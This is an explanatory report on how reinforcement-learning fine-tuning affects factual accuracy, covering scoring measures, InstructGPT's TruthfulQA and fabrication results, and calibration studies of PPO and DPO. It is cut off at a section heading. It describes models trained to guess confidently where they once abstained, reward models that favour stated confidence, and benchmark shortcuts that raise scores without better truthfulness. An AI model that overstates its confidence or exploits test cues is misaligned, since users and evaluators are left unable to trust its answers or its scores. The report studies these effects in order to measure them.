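# Hallucination regressions after reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: testing factual accuracy after each update and judging whether a drop is real

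## What a factual regression is and how it is scored

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Developers usually train it further, often in several rounds, so that it follows instructions better or solves harder problems. A round of training aimed at one skill can also change how the model answers factual questions. A factual regression is a change that makes the later version less reliable on facts than the earlier one. Developers can't observe reliability directly, so they estimate it from the model's score on a set of questions. That score can drop while the model is as good as before, or stay level while the model gets worse.

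### How training changes a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of text, most of it from the web. The model then continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

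In reinforcement learning, the model responds to a prompt, a scoring system returns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more probable. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this doesn't require anyone to write the right response. For InstructGPT, the reward came from a reward model, a second model that learned to predict human preferences. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to give higher rewards to the ones they preferred. The difference between two rewards represents the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other, so a difference of 1 means a person would prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. The contractors were supposed to consider truthfulness, but they could only penalize errors they noticed. If they preferred a fluent false answer to an admission of ignorance, the reward model learned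 that preference too.

Ouyang and colleagues then trained the model against this reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that raises the probability of well-rewarded answers in limited steps. In its plain form, training maximises

$$E\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where x is a prompt, y is a response from the model in training, r(x,y) is the reward, and π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives y in reply to x. The starting model is the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the starting model's. In words, the objective is expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. Suppose a response had a probability of 0.1 at the start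 and has 0.4 now. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.14 from its reward. This penalty keeps the model from drifting far in pursuit of quirks in the reward model. It has no special connection with truth, and it restrains a drift towards false answers only as much as a drift towards anything else.

Developers do not need a reward model when a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. A verification function gives correct responses a fixed reward and all others 0, and PPO uses these rewards to update the model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe adapted from Tulu 3 that still ends with this stage, after supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model. On factual questions, "I don't know" and a false answer both receive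 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

### Three changes that look alike

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" for overconfident, plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In this report, a hallucination is a confident false answer to a factual question. Some authors also count details that a summary adds to its source document, but that is a different failure and needs a different test.

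An update can produce more hallucinations because the model has lost knowledge and now gives false answers to questions it used to answer correctly. The model can also keep its knowledge but become less willing to abstain (decline to answer when its chance of being right is low), so it guesses where it used to say "I don't know". Or it can lose calibration, the agreement between the confidence a model gives its answers and how often they are right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model, which is correct on 75% of the answers to which it attaches 75% confidence. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues measured calibration by asking the model for a percentage along with its answer, and by asking each question 100 times and comparing how often the most frequent answer came up with how often such answers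 were right.

A hypothetical model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30. If an update makes it forget ten of the facts it had right and it invents answers in their place, the counts become 30 right, 40 wrong and 30 abstentions. If the update leaves every fact intact but the model guesses at 25 of the questions it used to decline, and one guess in five is correct, the counts become 45, 50 and 5. Wrong answers rise in both cases, but correct answers fall in the first and rise in the second. A pure loss of calibration leaves the counts at 40, 30 and 30. The model might now attach 95% confidence to its answers when only 57% of them are right, and a developer who counts only right and wrong answers would miss the change.

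### Four measures from three outcomes

The counts come from a grader, which is the program, model or person that marks each answer. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each. Their grading rules are typical. A response is correct if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. It is "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. The count of incorrect answers therefore includes some errors that the model did not state confidently.

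OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article that accompanies the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's models as percentages. Read as counts out of 100 questions, they yield four different measures:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 22% | 24% |
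| Wrong-answer rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 26% | 75% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions (correct ÷ correct and wrong) | 22/48 = 46% | 24/99 = 24% |
| Wrong share of non-correct replies (wrong ÷ wrong and abstained) | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy but far behind on the other three measures. Other pairs of models can split the measures differently. In the 2024 results of Wei and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku got 5% of questions right and 20% wrong and abstained on the rest, while GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong. Haiku does better on the wrong-answer rate and on the wrong share of non-correct replies (21% against 98%). GPT-4o does better on accuracy and on accuracy on attempted questions (38% against 21%). Haiku's wrong-answer rate was low because it abstained on most questions.

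The wrong share of non-correct replies can mislead comparisons between two versions of a model, because it can rise when the later version answers more questions correctly and gives no more false answers. With 40 correct, 30 wrong and 30 abstained replies, as before, the share is 30/60, or 50%. If the later version correctly answers 15 of the questions on which the earlier one abstained, the counts become 55, 30 and 15, and the share rises to 30/45, or 67%.

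Published "hallucination rates" use different denominators. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 expert-level questions, divides wrong answers by all replies that are not fully correct, including partly correct ones. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides one of its two hallucination rates by the number of responses that are not abstentions. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reports a hallucination rate without stating the denominator. For gpt-5-thinking-mini in the table, the same 26 wrong answers give a rate of 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on the denominator.

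The top-ranked model still depends on the metric. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the same benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score for correct minus wrong answers, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate.

### The price of a wrong answer

To settle such disagreements with a single number, one has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. The penalised score does this openly:

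$$\text{penalised score} = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \times \text{wrong-answer rate}$$

A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right about some question. If it answers, its expected score is p − λ(1 − p). If it abstains, the score is 0. Answering therefore pays only when p(1 + λ) > λ, which is to say when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

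With λ = 0 the threshold is 0, so any guess is worth making, even a random guess at a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Plain accuracy and the all-or-nothing reward in *Tulu 3* both score answers this way. The threshold rises to one half at λ = 1 and three quarters at λ = 3. If the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, its expected score for answering is 0.6 at λ = 0, 0.2 at λ = 1 and −0.6 at λ = 3, where abstaining is better.

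Kalai and colleagues do the reverse calculation, deriving the penalty from a confidence threshold. They propose that test instructions state a threshold t and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, apparently an error, since the formula gives 3.) They argue for stating the threshold because otherwise no single model can be best under every penalty unless it is always right, since a cautious model scores better than a bold one when the hidden penalty is severe but worse when it is mild.

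At λ = 0, o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 points to 22. At λ = 1 the scores are −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and at λ = 3 they are −201 and −56. The order flips at λ = 2/49, about 0.04, so anyone who thinks a false answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini. At λ = 1 and λ = 3 both models also score below a program that always replies "I don't know", which scores 0, because the penalised score is positive only when accuracy on attempted questions exceeds the threshold. Jackson and colleagues, who use λ = 1, acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth among the 36 they tested. That is a good reason to print the three counts next to any penalised score.

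The threshold describes what a test-taker would do if it knew its true probability of success, which a model may not know. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and warns that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows this probability. A badly calibrated model can respond to the penalty as intended and still choose the wrong questions to answer.

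The choice of λ can decide whether a change counts as a regression. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports that accuracy on the public part of AA-Omniscience was 11% higher than for Claude Opus 4.8, and the rate of hallucinations 6% higher. If those are percentage points of all questions, the penalised score changed by 11 − 6λ points, which is a gain of 5 at λ = 1, no change at about λ = 1.8, and a loss of 7 at λ = 3. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a similar pattern for Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net score. Successive releases can differ by much more than one round of reinforcement learning, so neither result shows the effect of a single round.

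### Comparing the old version with the new

A regression test isolates the effect of an update. The developer gives the old and new versions the same questions, with the same prompt, sampling settings, tool access and grader, and compares the counts. If any of these differs between the two runs, a lower score could come from that difference or from the update. When Artificial Analysis moved its benchmark to version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower. It noted that the drop "reflects the dataset change, not model regression". A change to the prompt can also be mistaken for a regression. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly. A developer who removed that sentence between runs could easily conclude that the update had made the model less willing to abstain.

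Even with everything fixed, a score moves by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error says by how much scores typically vary from draw to draw. For a proportion a, such as accuracy, measured on n independent questions, it is

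$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side.

Suppose the old version answers 40% of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 43%. If the new version scores 38%, its interval runs from 35% to 41%. On these two averages alone, the two-point drop could easily be chance. Using four times as many questions would only halve the standard error.

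The formula also works for the wrong-answer rate. The penalised score requires the general version, which is the standard deviation of the points per question divided by √n. A heavy penalty makes this score more sensitive to false answers but also much noisier. With 40% correct, 30% wrong, 30% abstained and λ = 3, the score on 1,000 questions is −50 points with a standard error of 5.3, more than three times the standard error of the accuracy.

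Because both versions answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is better than comparing two separate intervals. Questions that are hard for the old version are mostly hard for the new one too, and the question-by-question comparison removes this shared variation. Significance tests for regressions start from this comparison. More questions and better statistics reduce only the chance error. If the reference answers are wrong or the grader has changed, the comparison will still be misleading, and the standard error will not reflect the problem.

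## InstructGPT: two factual tests that moved in opposite directions

OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in two steps, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with PPO. Whether the final model got better or worse on facts depends on whether it is compared with GPT-3 or with the supervised fine-tuned model.

Ouyang and colleagues measured factual reliability with two tests. The first was *TruthfulQA* by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), a set of questions likely to elicit popular misconceptions. The second used customers' prompts that should be answered using only a supplied text, such as requests to summarise an article. Contractors marked whether the output contained information missing from the input. OpenAI also calls such additions hallucinations, but "fabrications" is a clearer name.

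The announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives roughly these scores:

| | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Fabrication (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both tests, so OpenAI could fairly announce that its new models make up facts less often. But the reinforcement-learning update started from the supervised model. Compared with that model, InstructGPT's TruthfulQA score nearly doubled, but its fabrication rate also doubled, from 8% to 17%. The paper reports a fabrication rate of 21% for InstructGPT, which would make the increase larger. The supervised step lowered the fabrication rate by about 33 percentage points, and reinforcement learning raised it again by at least 9.

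A customer moving from GPT-3 to InstructGPT cares about the total change, but a developer who wants to know what the update did needs to compare the new model with the one just before it. Using an earlier baseline can make reinforcement learning look worse than it is, because the comparison also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested four small open models before any fine-tuning, after the supervised step, and after either PPO or a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, but most of the fall came at the supervised step.

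The strength of the evidence for a rise in fabrication depends on how many outputs were compared. Few of the customers' prompts were of this type, so Ouyang and colleagues pooled the results of three model sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). With 100 independent outputs per model, a rise from 8% to 17% would be 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline. With 400, it would be 3.9, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

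If the rise is real, the contractors' instructions may explain part of it. They prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The reward model could have learned to score a full summary with one invented detail higher than a thin but accurate one. Another possible explanation is that the supervised model wrote shorter summaries, which left less room for invention. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate responses in a separate test on toxic language. Both explanations are guesses, and comparing fabrication in summaries of equal length would help to separate them.

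### What TruthfulQA measures

Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a language model gives false answers. The first is that it may have learned its training data too poorly, as when GPT-3 answered 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). The second is that it may have learned the data well, including the false things people often write. Lin and colleagues call errors of the second kind imitative falsehoods. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless reply about glass reflecting light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In most of the model families they tested, the largest models were the least truthful.

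TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. Its creators wrote all the questions. They tried a first batch on the largest GPT-3 and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more without trying them on the model.

This selection is unfair to GPT-3 as a baseline, because a model that was equally reliable overall but made different mistakes would score higher. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by using only the questions that had not gone through the filter. The improvement over GPT-3 shrank by a couple of percentage points but remained significant, so the selection explains little of the gain.

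The test has two main forms. In the free-answer form, the model writes a sentence and a grader judges whether it is true and whether it is informative. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. The share of answers that are both true and informative therefore matters more. For the best model that Lin and colleagues tested, 58% of answers were true but only 21% were both true and informative, compared with 94% and 87% for a person with internet access. In the multiple-choice form, the score was originally the probability the model assigned to the true reference answers, as a share of the total for all reference answers, true and false. The model did not see the options together.

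Neither form tests recall of obscure facts. The truth about cracking one's knuckles is easy to find, and a model fails the question by repeating the myth. A model that invents a little-known researcher's birthday has no popular myth to repeat. It lacks the date, so its error is of the first type, closer to the failed multiplication. Training can teach a model to reject myths without teaching it new dates, so it can do well on TruthfulQA and still invent biographies.

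The fabrication test doesn't cover this gap either, because it gives the model the relevant text. Ouyang and colleagues give an example that neither test would detect. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and attributed theories about the benefits to unnamed experts.

### One test, two directions

The scores within TruthfulQA can also disagree. The paper's appendix gives results from an automatic grader for two prompts. The default prompt contains six sample questions with answers. The cautious prompt adds an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. These are the percentages for the 175-billion-parameter models:

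| | Default: true | Default: true and informative | Cautious: true | Cautious: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 24.2 |
| Supervised model | 51.5 | 27.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| Plain PPO | 75.5 | 75.2 | 94.4 | 58.8 |
| InstructGPT | 71.2 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

InstructGPT is trained using PPO with some pretraining text mixed in. With the default prompt, it beats the supervised model on both measures. With the cautious prompt, it gives more answers that are true and informative, 31.5% against 20.6%, but false answers rise from 14.8% to 39.0% because it often did not follow the instruction to hold back, as the supervised model did. If true and informative answers count as correct and true but uninformative ones as abstentions, the penalised score changes by 10.9 − 24.2λ points, so the update is a gain only when λ is below 0.45.

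The automatic grader's results call for some caution. The grader, GPT-judge, was a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned on reference answers and on human verdicts about older models' output. It matched human verdicts on 90–96% of answers from models it had not seen in training. In the later conference version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the PPO models' gains. That version also changed the main finding that InstructGPT was truthful and informative "about twice as often" as GPT-3 to "more often". The metrics may have overstated the gains because InstructGPT tends to hedge at length and GPT-judge had learned from models that wrote differently. If GPT-judge also overrated InstructGPT's truthfulness under the cautious prompt, the true rise in false answers was larger than 24 points.

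Human graders confirmed a small but significant improvement over GPT-3, except that the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. Averaging over all sizes hides this drop.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models on public benchmarks for reading, common sense and translation. Plain PPO lost ground on several of them. They call such a loss an "alignment tax", meaning a drop in other abilities as the price of making a model follow instructions. The 175-billion-parameter models scored as follows with a few worked examples in the prompt:

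| | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Plain PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (answer from a passage, or reply that the answer is not there) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with counting and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choose the sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The remedy was to keep some pretraining going during PPO. It adds this term to the PPO objective:

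$$\gamma \, E_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

In the new term, x is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The term rewards the model for still assigning that passage a high probability, and γ sets its weight. Plain PPO has γ = 0. Ouyang and colleagues found that γ = 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes. The SQuADv2 score recovered completely, the HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's, and the translation and DROP scores recovered most of what they had lost.

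Ouyang and colleagues also tested a seemingly simpler remedy on the smallest model, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. They raised β, the penalty's weight, to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but the regressions remained and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts, most of which are unlike a reading or translation test. Pretraining text is far more varied.

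The baseline matters here as well, because most of the loss came at the supervised step, before PPO. On HellaSwag, GPT-3 lost its five points at that step, and PPO recovered nearly two. Without worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 at the supervised step and then to 13.1 after PPO. Adding the pretraining mix raised it only to 15.2.

The mix roughly doubled training time and may have reduced truthfulness. InstructGPT scores below plain PPO on all four measures in the TruthfulQA results above. This is what one would expect if the errors are imitative, because training on web text makes all of that text more probable, including its common errors. The size of the drop is uncertain because the grader is biased towards PPO models. Still, a developer who tested the mix only on the benchmarks it was meant to repair would not have seen the drop.

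### Guessable answers and the 2025 revision

Many later users of TruthfulQA, including OpenAI for GPT-4, preferred the multiple-choice form because it needs no grader. It became common to show the model all the options at once, which made the answer easier to guess. Several of the false options are often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out is probably right. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules of this kind could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question.

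In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, matched in format and length where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, so Evans and colleagues concluded that models had not exploited the old shortcut much. But guessing earns 50% with two options and only about 20% with five or six, so a model could have gained something from the shortcut and still scored higher on the new version.

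The revision also contains cues to the true answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation is the main cue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a result by Chandak and colleagues, whose small language model reached 83% after training on the answers alone. Both results come from systems trained to find the cues, so they don't prove that an ordinary model uses them. But reinforcement learning often changes a model's style, and an update that made a model more likely to choose answers beginning with "No" could raise its score without making it more truthful.

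Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem. On the 476 of 790 pairs that remain, their classifier performs close to chance, and 14 open models rank in largely the same order as before.

The problems caused by TruthfulQA's age are harder to fix. One question asks when the most recent pandemic occurred, and its answer can change. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so they may be in models' training data, and Evans, Chua and Lin acknowledge that developers may target TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, during post-training. By early 2025, the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance.

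### TruthfulQA as a regression test

A rise in TruthfulQA after an update is therefore weak evidence of better factual reliability. A fall can still be informative, because the old and new versions have usually had much the same exposure to the questions, so exposure alone is unlikely to explain it. The update could have made the model more willing to repeat popular myths, perhaps because the reward favoured agreement with what people already believe. A fall could also reflect a change of style, which the 476-pair subset helps to rule out. At 85% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 points either way on all 790 pairs and 3.2 on the subset, so small drops are hard to detect in the average scores. To detect lost knowledge of obscure facts, or more guessing at them, the developer needs a different test, such as SimpleQA.

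The free-answer form is closer to what users see, and *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), a study of truthfulness tests in several languages, found that a language model's grades match human judgments better than multiple-choice scores do. The developer should run this form with both a default and a cautious prompt, and count answers separately as true and informative, uninformative, or false. The InstructGPT case is also a reason to have people check the grader. If the verdict changes on a tenth of the 817 questions, they would have about 80 pairs of answers to read.

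## GPT-4 and Llama 3: rewards that favour confident answers

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. Its score rose sharply after post-training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human preferences, but its calibration got worse. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so exposure to them may explain some of the gain. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained and post-trained versions did equally well on average.

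### Expected calibration error

Researchers measure calibration by sorting a model's answers into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did this with practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

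Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps over all bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The first bin is off by 20 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

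OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answers A, B, C and D on each question with how often those answers were correct. OpenAI reports that the average gap, called the expected calibration error (ECE), rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 in the post-trained one, or from less than one percentage point to more than seven.

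ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, nor does it measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0, but its confidence does not help in deciding which answers to trust. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that the confidence is uninformative.

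OpenAI's comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B from successive training stages. It defines confidence by how a model's answers to a question are distributed over different meanings. The pretrained and supervised versions were better calibrated than the third, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO) and was significantly miscalibrated. DPO needs no separate reward model.

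The paper explains the result by the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. DPO's loss lacks this property because it depends on how much training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Results from one small model and its fine-tuned versions are weak evidence about GPT-4, but they point to preference training rather than fine-tuning in general.

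### Llama 3 and Tulu 2 before and after preference training

Users rarely see a model's internal probabilities and instead rely on the confidence it states. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore asked models to follow each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. They compared Llama3-8B after supervised fine-tuning with a version also trained with PPO, and the open model Tulu-2-7B with its DPO version. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the supervised models used a fairly wide range of scores, while the PPO and DPO versions mostly gave scores near the top. The same pattern appeared on five other question sets.

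Leng and colleagues then ran PPO themselves, starting from supervised versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each model before and after PPO on six question sets, once with direct answers and once with step-by-step explanations, for a total of 24 comparisons. They conclude that ordinary PPO worsened calibration while generally improving accuracy. Accuracy clearly improved, rising in 21 of the 24 comparisons, but the calibration results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Calibration error (ECE) rose in 11 comparisons and fell in 13, including 9 of the 12 on Llama3-8B. AUC fell in 15 of the 24.

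The models did become more confident, though. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, average confidence rose in all 24 comparisons, by up to 2.3 points. ECE often fell anyway because accuracy rose by more. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 41% to 47% and its estimated confidence from 87% to 89%. Its ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.43, but the model was still far too confident.

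A model can therefore become overconfident without becoming less accurate. The models in these tests had to answer every question, so whenever accuracy rose, the wrong-answer rate fell. A developer should look at average confidence and accuracy separately, because a lower ECE can come from a change in either.

In a further run, Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so that the unmodified reward model also scored the stated confidence. ECE rose in 9 of the 12 comparisons on Llama3-8B. On direct answers to school maths problems, accuracy was 0.1046 and ECE was 0.8954, which sum to exactly 1, and AUC was exactly 0.5, so the model almost certainly stated maximum confidence every time, although nearly nine in ten answers were wrong. PPO seems to damage stated confidence more when the reward model scores it.

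### The same answer with a different number

To find the cause, Leng and colleagues tested the reward models directly. They used RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a "chosen" response that should score higher than a "rejected" one. They appended a random confidence score to these responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. In two of the conditions, the reward model scored the same response with a high number and with a low one, so any difference in reward came from the number alone.

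These are the results for the reward model used in the Llama3-8B training, leaving out ties. The last column is for a corrected version of that model, described below.

| Comparison | Original reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Same chosen response: high confidence gets the higher reward | 97% | 64% |
| Same rejected response: high confidence gets the higher reward | 94% | 38% |
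| No confidence scores: chosen response beats rejected | 83% | 82% |
| Chosen response with low confidence beats rejected with high | 48% | 69% |

The original model preferred confidence in a bad response 94% of the time, which is a mistake, though one could defend the same preference for a good response. The last row is more worrying. The reward model picked the better response in 83% of pairs without confidence scores, but in slightly under half when the scores favoured the worse response.

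All the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested had the bias to some degree, including Tulu 2's DPO version. A DPO model can serve as a reward model because the change in a response's probability since the start of training implies a reward. When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction asking for a confidence score and kept only the numbers, the bias weakened but did not disappear.

The experiment has limits. A rejected response may be accurate and have lost because of its tone or length. A reward model might also penalise "Confidence: 2" after a full answer on how to clean a car because the combination is odd, rather than because it expresses doubt. The experiment did not include replies such as "I don't know", so a bias against abstention is inferred from the bias against low confidence scores. The percentages count how often the confident version won but not by how much, and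 the effect on training depends on that margin.

### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. For each prompt x, it takes the chosen response c and the rejected response r, each with a high (h) and a low (l) random confidence score, and minimises

$$-E\left[\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,c,h) - R(x,c,l)\bigr) + \log \sigma\bigl(R(x,r,l) - R(x,r,h)\bigr)\right]$$

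R is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference between two rewards into a probability. The first term trains the reward model to favour high confidence in chosen responses, and the second trains it to favour low confidence in rejected ones. This step produced the corrected model in the table above. The second term was only partly effective, since the corrected model still scored high confidence above low confidence for 38% of the rejected responses.

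PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It first removes the confidence score from the response and computes a reward r̂ for what remains. It then compares this with r̄, a running average of recent rewards, and sets the final reward to

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

where s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Leng and colleagues set w to 2, and the formula then simplifies to

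$$r = \bar r + 2s\,(\hat r - \bar r)$$

A response with zero confidence receives the running average whatever its content, much as an abstention receives a fixed 0 under the penalised score. If the running average is 1, a response worth 2 receives 3 with full confidence and 1 with none. A response worth 0 receives −1 with full confidence and 1 with none, so admitting doubt gives a higher reward in that case.

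However, stating an accurate confidence doesn't maximize this reward, so the rule, like DPO's loss, isn't proper. Because the reward is linear in s, the model does best by stating full confidence when its response is expected to beat the average, and none otherwise. Under this rule, a response with a 60% chance of being right should carry a confidence of 100% or 0%. If PPO-C improves calibration, it is probably because training stops well before the model reaches these extremes.

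On Llama3-8B with direct answers, the versions scored as follows:

| | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 71.8% | 0.21 | 41.1% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 46.5% | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.22 | 44.1% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 47.0% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
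| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 44.6% | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M lowered ECE in 23 of the 24 comparisons and PPO-C in all of them. When Llama3-8B answered the maths problems step by step, PPO-M lowered its ECE by 6.6 points and raised its accuracy by 3.1 points. AUC improved less often, in 13 of 24 comparisons for PPO-M and 16 for PPO-C. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C's AUC was 0.49, so stated confidence gave no detectable information about which answers were right. Much of the gain in ECE must have come from lowering confidence across the board, which helps users who take the numbers at face value but doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

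When Leng and colleagues raised PPO-C's w from 0.5 to 2, calibration improved, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 8.03 to 7.87 out of 10. Combining the two remedies worked no better than using one. A DPO version of the PPO-M correction cut Mistral-7B's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.29 to 0.10, again with direct answers, and accuracy rose from 62% to 66%.

### From a biased reward to false answers

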